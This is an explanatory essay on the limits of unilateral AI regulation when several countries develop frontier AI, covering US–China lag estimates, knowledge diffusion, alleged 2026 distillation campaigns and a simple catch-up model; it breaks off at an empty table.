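# Fast followers and the limits of domestic regulation when a technology is developed in many places

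## What a domestic rule can and cannot control

A country's laws bind people, firms and laboratories within its territory. Its government can inspect a laboratory at home, set conditions for products on its own market and withhold public money from research, but it has far less power over a laboratory abroad. This hardly matters when only one country can build a technology, because stopping the work there stops it everywhere. When capable groups in several countries pursue the same technology, a rule in one country may change who does the work, where and how soon, but not whether someone does it.

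The problem is older than artificial intelligence. Critics of restrictions on embryonic stem cell research warned that the work would simply go abroad. The same problem has come up with frontier AI, where the frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich 2026), an investor's annual survey of the field, records calls that year for slower progress from Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, and from employees of several leading laboratories. A deliberate slowdown of this kind is usually called pacing, and the most common objection is that China would not slow down too.

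### Leaders, followers and the distance between them

The leader is the developer or country at the frontier. In AI that country is the United States, where developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on their combined results from many tests. A follower reaches the same capability later, as Chinese developers have done over that period.

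A fast follower arrives soon after the leader, partly by using what the leader has shown, published, sold or failed to protect. For example, a company might wait for a rival to prove a training method, then adopt it at a fraction of the cost. The newsletter ChinaTalk uses the cycling term "drafting" instead. Its article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a rider who keeps pace with less effort because the leader ahead blocks some of the wind.

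A follower's distance behind a leader can be measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. The lag is how long ago the leader first reached the capability the follower has now. If one firm builds a battery with a certain range in 2030 and a foreign firm matches it in 2033, the lag in 2033 is three years. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped today. If the first firm closed its laboratory in 2033 and the foreign firm then took five years to match its latest battery, the catch-up time would be five years.

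The economist Li Gan's model of two competing AI powers, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), gives a reason why the second number would be larger. Gan splits a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, the part that comes from the leader's work. For example, a laboratory advances by diffusion when it adopts a promising technique from a rival's blog post. In the model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast while the follower is far behind and slows as the follower catches up. At the end, only the follower's own research is left, and that may be slow.

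A follower that depends on the leader's work also has no obvious way to overtake it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a laboratory with little computing power can gain on a richer one: find better algorithms and data first, replicate the richer laboratory's innovations, or train on the output of its models. Only the first offers a chance of overtaking, because the other two rely on what the richer laboratory has already done.

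Diffusion also commonly means the spread of a technology's use through an economy. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) uses the word this way, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Its example is electricity, which raised American productivity only decades after the dynamo, when factories had reorganised around it. Gan uses the word for the spread of the ability to build a technology, and a country may do well at diffusion in one sense and badly in the other.

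Displacement occurs when a restriction ends an activity in one place and causes it to reappear in another. If a state bans an experiment and its researchers repeat it across the border, the ban has displaced the experiment. If a foreign laboratory was going to do the work anyway, it is simply catching up, and the ban didn't cause its work, even if it finishes the week after the ban. So growth abroad after a restriction at home is weak evidence of displacement until someone works out what would have happened without the restriction.

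### Two aims that one rule may serve differently

A government may restrict a technology to protect people inside its jurisdiction. Laboratory and product safety rules have this aim, and they succeed if workers, neighbours and customers are harmed less. A government may also want to delay or prevent the technology worldwide, which it achieves only if the technology is developed later everywhere, or not at all.

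Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate a model's systemic risks, act to reduce them and report serious incidents (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or elementary arithmetic steps. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, already qualifies. European regulators can therefore demand safety work from an American firm that wants European customers.

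Suppose the Union went further and forbade anyone on its territory to train a model above that threshold. The ban would keep such training runs out of Europe's data centres but would barely affect the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts two notable AI models from Europe in 2025, against 50 from the United States and 30 from China. The count comes from a hand-picked database, but a different selection would be unlikely to reverse the ratio. This limit is not a fault in the Act, which does not try to slow AI worldwide. A campaigner who supports such a law in the hope of delaying dangerous AI expects something it was not designed to do.

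How well a domestic rule protects residents depends on how the harm spreads. A faulty medical device injures patients where hospitals use it, and the government there can ban it. Pathogens and self-spreading malware cross borders on their own, so a rule for domestic developers leaves residents exposed to mistakes made abroad.

If the follower keeps racing regardless, a domestic rule may even do more harm than good. In Gan's model, each country's AI programme has its own chance of causing a global catastrophe. A monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country lowers the chance that its programme causes a catastrophe but raises the total chance of one, because the ceiling slows the leader late, at high capability, just when the follower can catch up. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so this result is a possibility, not a forecast. It is still a reason to ask whether a proposed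 rule lowers the total risk or only the country's own contribution to it.

### How the worldwide aim fails

The simplest failure occurs when the leader holds back, followers keep working, and one of them eventually gains the capability that the rule was supposed to postpone. The delay can still be worthwhile if someone uses the time to make the technology safer.

Research or firms may also move to more permissive countries. A company can put its next laboratory in one, a scientist can accept a post there, and investors can send their money there. The threat of departure can weaken a rule while parliament is still debating it, because governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms, research and investment. Economists and lawyers call this adjustment regulatory competition.

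Finally, other governments may decline to match the rule because they rate the danger lower, want the industry for themselves, or distrust the country asking them to stop. Their refusal then becomes an argument against the rule at home. Amodei, whom Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, since Chinese projects that had not slowed down would otherwise pull ahead. When Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

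The three failures need different remedies. Better protection of the leader's knowledge may hold back a follower that copies, but it does not stop a firm from moving abroad. A subsidy may keep the firm at home, but it does not change the position of unwilling foreign governments. Only some form of agreement or pressure can do that, and it requires diplomacy, which a domestic regulator usually has no mandate to conduct.

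There is a serious argument that the first failure is less likely than it looks, at least in AI. If followers depend on the leader's work, slowing the leader slows them too. *America First* notes that some people in the American debate say both that China copies American models and that China would overtake the United States if American development paused. Both can be true only if Chinese developers could replace what they now copy with their own research. The essay is admittedly speculative, and it calls for a measurement that nobody yet has, the share of each foreign model that derives from the public capabilities of American ones. ChinaTalk tries to estimate something similar and concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than many people assume. Much of the disagreement over acting alone depends on the size of that share. If followers do rely on the leader, a domestic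 rule also slows developers outside its jurisdiction, but only for as long as they remain dependent.

### What makes a technology hard to govern from one place

A single government can restrict some technologies much more easily than others. Caputo explains why regulators in the early 2020s thought frontier AI was one of the easy ones. Better models came from larger training runs, which needed scarce chips and a great deal of energy, and a regulator could trace those purchases to a few big companies. Each of these conditions can disappear, which would make frontier AI harder for one government to restrict.

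The number of capable groups matters most directly, because each one has to hold back. Writing about national competition in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues that China as a whole carries on if one or two of its AI companies stumble. Likewise, persuading two companies out of twenty to stop achieves little and sends their customers to the other eighteen.

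When a technology's inputs are cheap or common, new groups can develop it. In AI, the largest training runs grow steadily more expensive, which keeps the number of frontier firms small, but better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two consequences of this falling cost: an access effect, where more actors can train a model of a given level, and a performance effect, where those who already had the means can train a better one. A government might therefore supervise every frontier firm and still lose track, a few years later, of who can build what those firms have today. For a hazard that starts at a fixed level of capability, the larger group of later developers matters more than the frontier firms.

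Knowledge is easier to copy than machinery. Some of it is in files that a spy can steal or a company can publish. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, stays in circulation whatever its developer's government later decides. Other knowledge is in people's heads, and Masoud, again drawing on Ding, notes that Britain tried to keep its skilled steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution but largely failed. Masoud expects some AI capabilities to become common goods, while the need for computing power, data and integration work holds others back.

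Even a sound rule fails when the work it covers is hard to observe. An inspector can find a data centre, which is large and draws a lot of power, but cannot tell from the building what its chips are computing. Developers are also voluntarily disclosing less. According to Stanford HAI, they withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems. Caputo notes that developers increasingly gain capability by letting a trained model compute for longer on each question, which a legal threshold based on training operations can miss entirely.

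The last feature is the reward for going ahead. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer, according to Benaich. A firm that sits out a year of such growth gives up a great deal, and so does its government if it believes military advantage depends on the same systems. A large reward also makes it more worthwhile to get round the rule.

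### Who develops frontier AI in late 2026

Benaich and Gul both name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three American companies competing at the frontier. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are behind them in the United States. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware at the end of November, reported scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the start-up Moonshot AI, had 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

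China has many more developers, but none is at the frontier on that index. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours sorts them into technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai). Most release their best models with open weights. Gul, whose standard for "frontier-grade" is looser than Epoch AI's, counts dozens of companies with competitive models. His examples show how hard it is to predict who will enter next. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model called LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and, by Gul's account, trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

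Few notable models come from outside these two countries. Stanford HAI credits South Korea with five in 2025 and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. This count somewhat understates Britain's stake, because Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models, works from both London and the United States. Taiwan develops no frontier models, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

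Legal authority over developers is concentrated in the same places. The United States can directly regulate all three frontier companies, and China can regulate the companies closest behind them. Most other governments have almost no developers to regulate, but they can set terms for the AI their residents buy.

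## How followers use the leader's work

A follower may get ideas, trained researchers, cheap datasets or stolen files from the leader. These reach the follower at different speeds, and each is useless unless the follower already has something else, usually computing power. If the leader stopped work, some would stop arriving within months, while others would continue for years.

### Ideas and people

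A leader's success first shows followers that something can be done. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, every rival could see that a language model could attract a mass audience. An unnamed source in *The Imitation Trap*, an AI Under Heaven article on Chinese AI, says DeepSeek was then considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. The source says the company would probably be working on self-driving cars today if its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had not seen ChatGPT and decided to bet on language models.

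When a leader shows that something can be done, followers learn this as soon as the news reaches them, and the knowledge can't be withdrawn. This removes the doubt about whether the engineering will work, so a company can commit money that it would otherwise have spread over several approaches. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and work hard to repeat it. The proof doesn't shorten the engineering, and the follower still has to supply the staff, the chips and the data.

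Publications and products reveal more. Competitors can study them to work out how the technology was built, a practice called reverse engineering. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months, although little information about it was public. Several laboratories also built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. DeepSeek's version, R1, may have needed only a tenth of o1's training computation, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

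Repeating a leader's work takes months because a published idea rarely includes every detail a follower needs. The follower must find out which parts matter, then start its own training run, which may take another three months while the leader moves on. Epoch AI notes that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. If copying were easy, they could presumably skip many of those experiments.

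Leaders can also use followers' ideas. DeepSeek has published methods that make models cheaper to run, and American developers are free to use them. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas helps a follower enough to make up for having a tenth of the computing power. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

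Staff who change employers bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising experiments failed. Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions* gives the example of Yao Shunyu, a former senior researcher at OpenAI who is now Tencent's AI scientist. He thinks a Chinese company could lead the world within three to five years. A new employee can share such knowledge from the first day, but much of it concerns very large training runs, so it is worth less to a laboratory that cannot afford them.

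The leader has the advantage in hiring. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly twice what DeepSeek pays, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But China depends less and less on their return. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. An American slowdown would not reduce that supply.

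### What becomes cheaper with time

A follower can gain just by waiting. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks and the automatic scoring together make up an environment. For example, an environment might contain a program with a bug and tests that pass once the model has fixed the bug.

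Frontier developers pay a premium for the newest training environments and datasets. Months later, according to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell them more widely at much lower prices. If the price fell to a tenth, a follower could buy the same material and spend the savings elsewhere, though it would still need the chips and software to run the training. Followers also depend indirectly on the leader, because suppliers might never develop an expensive environment if no frontier company would pay the initial price.

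Falling computing costs also reward waiting, because they bring existing capabilities within reach of many more groups, which Pilz, Heim and Brown described in 2023 as the access effect. But they also help the leader reach new capabilities first, through the performance effect. Suppose that the computation needed for any given level halves every year, and that the leader can afford 16 times as much computation as the follower. If both budgets stay the same, the follower reaches the leader's present level after four years, because 16 halved four times is one. By then, the leader has reached a level that would have required 256 times the follower's budget at the start.

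Real developers raise their budgets every year, so a sixteenfold disadvantage puts a follower much less than four years behind. The example still shows why falling costs should be treated separately from the other channels. Costs fall because of work by chip designers and researchers all over the world, and they would keep falling, perhaps more slowly, if the leading developer shut down.

An open-weight release gives followers the most at once, because anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further from the day it appears. But the leading American companies don't release the weights of their best models, so little of China's progress can come from this channel today. Open weights mostly help developers who are further behind. After DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, several other Chinese companies released open-weight models too, and Epoch AI reports that Baidu gave up its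 commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as one reason. A start-up anywhere can now build on a Chinese model instead of training one from scratch, whatever happens in the United States.

### Copying the model itself

In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one AI model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. For example, a developer that wants a model to fix software collects a stronger model's solutions to many software problems, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the remaining solutions word by word. A stronger model can also score the weaker model's attempts, according to the legal research group LawAI.

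The technique is valuable because finding those solutions is expensive. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A model learning by trial and error produces many failures for each success, and a distiller can collect the successes without generating the failures. In one experiment the article describes, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

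A follower can copy an easy or narrow skill into a tiny model, but harder skills need a model closer in size to the original, and therefore more chips. R1 uses 37 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each word it produces. In Epoch AI's comparison of R1 with its distilled versions, R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. On the harder problems of the AIME competition, R1 scored 79.8% and the smallest model only 28.9%.

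The follower must already have a decent model to improve. It also needs substantial computing power, as even Anthropic concedes in a passage cited in IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Training on a strong model's outputs sometimes makes the follower's model worse, because the outputs interact badly with its earlier training.

Followers can distill only the models the leader sells, but they can start as soon as a model goes on sale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic found that the Chinese distillation campaigns against it all targeted its generally available models, not the more restricted Mythos.

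Distillation is also a common practice. Companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree. LawAI also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who considers legitimate distillation vital to making open models. The dispute is over using a company's model without permission to build a competing one.

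Theft could reach further than distillation, because a spy or a disloyal employee might take the weights of an unreleased model. The thief's laboratory would then match that model as soon as it had the hardware to run it. ChinaTalk lists theft as one way Chinese developers may gain, but does not estimate how much they have gained from it. Stealing only the weights would not teach the thief how to build the next model. *The Imitation Trap* describes a Soviet official who handed engineers a smuggled Texan microchip and ordered them to copy it exactly. The historian Chris Miller argues that this policy of copying meant the Soviet Union would always be second in chips.

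### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Anthropic published its first detailed accusation in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). OpenAI and Google have described similar activity on their services. Toner points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all treated it as a breach of their terms of service, which is a violation of contract.

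The US government soon took up the complaint. In April, Kratsios said that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable asked American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three firms Anthropic had named in February. Its main charge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), was that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

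Anthropic's own figures grew over the year. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports what the company told US senators in June. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives two of the much larger figures Anthropic published in September, two days after the advisory.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period | Reported by |
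|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | Interconnects |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | Interconnects |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | Interconnects |
| June | Alibaba | nearly 29 million | April to June | Constantin |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Exame |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | The Next Web |
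| September | DeepSeek | over 12 million | 14 days in July | Exame |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. A count of exchanges also does not show how much a model improved. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, made this point about the February numbers in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. But Moonshot and MiniMax together collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. Lambert's own team had used about 20 billion for a comparable stage of training, so he accepted that the two companies' data could meaningfully improve a model.

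The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their gains, though this is not a denial that they use it. A memo from Fudan University (2026) points to the politics of the February announcement, in which Anthropic also argued for restricting exports of AI chips to China. The Hindustan Times reports that few researchers at Chinese laboratories consider it unethical to train on American models, since American companies built those models from internet text they had obtained freely.

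Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It detected the exchanges, decided which company was behind them and published the totals, and it wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. On the other hand, it expects its countermeasures to cost it perhaps 5–7% of its revenue, which it would be unlikely to accept if it had made the problem up. Chinese models also measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Their self-identification is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can pick up such phrases from ordinary web pages. Still, large-scale distillation very probably took place, though it is harder to work out how much it contributed.

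### Imitators and parallel racers

For *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner collected data from firms on 48 new products in the older industries of chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% of what the original had cost and took about 70% of the time. In about one case in seven, imitation was at least as expensive as innovation, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its patents did not disclose. Even so, competitors had imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

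These figures are old, and figures for products like chemicals may not apply to language models. Still, a typical imitator in the study paid about two thirds of what the innovator had paid to develop the product. An imitator that could afford that much might well have been able to pay the full cost of development, only later.

Some companies that appear to imitate a leader were developing a similar product at the same time and finished later. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, often sell follow-on drugs, which work in much the same way as an earlier drug and which critics dismiss as "me-too" drugs. In *Competitiveness in Follow-on Drug R&D* (2011), Joseph DiMasi and Laura Faden looked at when the development of each drug began and found that many follow-on drugs were already in development before regulators approved the first drug of their kind.

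For a government that wants to stop a technology, it matters a great deal whether followers copy the leader or work in parallel. Suppose two companies begin testing drugs against the same protein in 2030, and one wins approval in 2036 and the other in 2037. If the first company had closed in 2031, the second might still have finished in 2037, and its drug would then have been the first of its kind. An observer who sees only the approvals might instead conclude that the second company copied the first within a year.

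AI developers are hard to sort this way because they rarely disclose when a project began. A company can also change from one kind of follower into the other. DeepSeek seems to have entered the field because of ChatGPT, but it now has its own researchers and methods and would probably continue if OpenAI stopped work.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models. According to the Chinese technology publication LatePost, he argued that distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the frontier but would hardly ever let ByteDance pass it. He accepted that the company was falling behind as a result. ByteDance can sustain this because it has other sources of revenue. *The Imitation Trap* also cites a report by the news site The Information that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. Whatever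 the reason, at least one large Chinese developer is prepared to lose ground for a while in order to depend less on the leader.

### How much of China's progress is diffusion?

The most explicit estimate of how much distillation helps followers comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think-tank, as reported by ChinaTalk. According to the Institute, leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute infers from how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past that this advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead. It then uses experiments such as those with R1 to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, close to the average of seven months that Epoch AI measured.

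Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so if every doubling equals the same amount of time, each corresponds to slightly more than three months. Recovering 6.5 months through distillation would therefore help a Chinese developer about as much as two doublings, or four times its present computing power. Epoch AI also guesses that distillation brings several-fold savings, though probably not tenfold. The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on the same scarce evidence from R1.

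ChinaTalk suspects that American work shortens China's lag by more than the estimated 6.5 months, since the estimate leaves out theft, hiring, published techniques and cheaper data. It also adds about two months to the lag because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. These two adjustments conflict. If computing power alone predicts a lag of 13 months and the true lag is nine, distillation and every other channel together account for only four months, which is less than 6.5. The 13-month prediction may be too short, or diffusion may matter less than ChinaTalk thinks, and the available data are not enough to tell which.

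Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington reaches a similar result to the Institute's. He told the Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double. In the September advisory, the agencies go further and call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop their models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

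Lambert, however, does not think distillation is crucial to what Chinese laboratories can do, and he doubts that its effect can easily be expressed in months. His main reason is that in large-scale reinforcement learning, a model must learn from its own attempts, so another model's outputs cannot replace them, and generating those attempts uses most of the computing power. Chinese laboratories therefore have to do this work themselves, and he judges from their published research that they do it very well. DeepSeek had already trained one version of R1 to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples from a teacher, although its answers were harder to read.

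Lambert also rejects the idea that a student model can never overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation inside the company. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic had full access to both models, while a foreign competitor sees only what a customer sees. He was also writing in February, when the alleged total was 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million from five firms in five months.

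The two camps are partly answering different questions. Lambert asks whether Chinese developers could manage without American outputs, and they probably could. They might run more reinforcement learning of their own, or pay human experts to write worked solutions, as American developers do. The Institute asks how far behind they would be without distillation, and here their shortage of chips is a disadvantage. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese start-ups lack computing power because of American export controls and limited capital. Lambert himself describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. Losing it would slow Chinese developers without stopping them, and the delay might shrink once they had built a replacement.

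The answer probably also differs from skill to skill. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers have borrowed most in agentic coding, where a model writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges concentrated on it, and Alibaba's later campaign targeted software engineering. China also appears to be closest to the United States in this area. An average lag in months can hide large differences in dependence between skills.

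Coding matters more than most skills because AI research is largely software work. CNAS (2026), a security think-tank in Washington, warns that Chinese developers are securing the gains from distillation just as AI may begin to speed up its own development, and notes MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If that continues, a follower could use the abilities it gained through distillation to do its own research, and become harder for other countries to slow. Researchers at Chinese laboratories are less hopeful, telling the Hindustan Times that AI systems which build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that a company relying on distillation will not have.

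Better evidence may come from the American companies' attempts to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If distillation narrows the gap by about half a year, the gap should widen noticeably as new Chinese models appear. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might grow to nine months. However, the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so either change could explain a wider gap.

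## How long a leader can slow down before it is overtaken

How long a leader can slow down before it is overtaken depends on how far behind the follower is and how long it would take to catch up. Researchers can estimate the follower's lag from published test scores. Catch-up time is harder to estimate because it depends on how well followers would progress without new advances from the leader to learn from, and the United States has never stopped long enough for anyone to observe this.

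### How far behind China is

Epoch AI reports an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, but the lag ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025. If followers had kept moving at their usual speed, a ten-month American pause would have lost the lead when the lag was four months but not when it was 14.

Epoch AI takes these figures from its Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale even if their results come from different tests. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains how it works in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each test gets a difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A statistical procedure then gives each model the score that best predicts all its results. GPT-5 has 150 points on this scale, and the frontier has gained about 14 points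 a year since September 2024.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model in the scores Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, with 157.3 points. OpenAI had released a slightly weaker model on 5 February and a slightly stronger one on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind OpenAI when it came out on 16 July. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points, which is consistent with a lag of about three to eight months.

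The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It drops when a follower releases a new flagship, then grows by a month every month until the next one. No Chinese model in the table had beaten Kimi K3 by September, when Kimi K3's capability was six to seven months old. Two analysts who look at the same model a few weeks apart can therefore report lags of five and seven months. In December, 80,000 Hours put the lag at six and a half months, while Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* put it at around six.

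Comparing open and closed models gives a shorter lag. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This comparison leaves out closed Chinese models and includes open American ones, so it measures China's lag only approximately. The average gap in scores was eight points, which the frontier would take nearly seven months to gain at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore probably near the low end of what the scores support.

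The choice of tests can change the answer even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 finds that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind at its release. That index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agentic tasks, and Chinese developers do well at both. Kimi K3 looked even better on the 35 tests that Moonshot itself chose, beating GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model one week older, on 19 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking, biology or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. A government that wants to slow down because it fears AI-assisted cyberattacks would need to know the lag in hacking, which may be quite different from the lag on a general index.

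All these figures compare models that customers can use. ChinaTalk adds two months for unreleased American models, but that is one writer's estimate, and only the companies know the true figure. Chinese developers seem to rush their models out, whereas Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected outside organisations did.

Forecasts of when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview come closer to estimating catch-up time. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores until it reached Mythos Preview's estimated score, and got March 2027, 11 months after the model's limited release. Moonshot's own trend, which is steeper, gives December 2026, or 8.6 months. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a Zhipu co-founder expected a Chinese equal before the end of 2026 and that the think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027.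 These intervals are longer than the lag of about five months because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of earlier American models.

These forecasts extrapolate from the progress Chinese developers made while new American models kept appearing. After an American halt, catching up would presumably take longer than forecast.

The lag may soon grow for reasons unrelated to any American slowdown. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Zhipu may delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later because the United States has restricted renting advanced chips abroad. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company could go more than a year between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its lag would keep growing during that time.

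Industry insiders' forecasts have also shifted. In January, Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

### If the leader stops

Gan's model puts numbers on how far catch-up time can exceed the lag. In its simplest version, the follower's speed is

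a + dG

where a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap between leader and follower, and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. It is convenient to measure the gap in months of leader progress, so that a leader at full speed moves one unit a month. If d is 0.1 and the gap is six, diffusion adds 0.6 of a unit that month. When the gap has shrunk to two, diffusion adds only 0.2.

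Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. From then on, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed. After t months the gap is

G = (G₀ + a/d) e<sup>−dt</sup> − a/d

and it reaches zero after

T = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = dG₀ / a

Here T is the catch-up time, and u is the part of the follower's speed that came from the leader at the moment of the halt, divided by the part that came from its own research.

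Nobody has measured a or d directly, but Gan works them out from a lag and a catch-up time. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its two parts must add up to the leader's speed, so a + dG₀ = 1. The ratio of catch-up time to lag then depends on u alone:

T / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9, so a is about 0.20 and d about 0.133. The follower's own research would move it at a fifth of the leader's speed, and diffusion would supply the other four fifths.

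With these numbers, a follower that starts six months behind is 3.5 months behind after the leader has been idle for three months, and 1.9 months behind after six. The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months but takes another six to close the rest.

### If the leader only slows down

If the leader moves at speed v instead of stopping, the gap G grows by v each month and shrinks by a + dG. It settles at (v − a)/d, where the two rates are equal. If v is less than a, this value is negative, so the follower eventually passes the leader.

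| Leader's speed | Gap in the long run (months of full-speed progress) | Catch-up time at that gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
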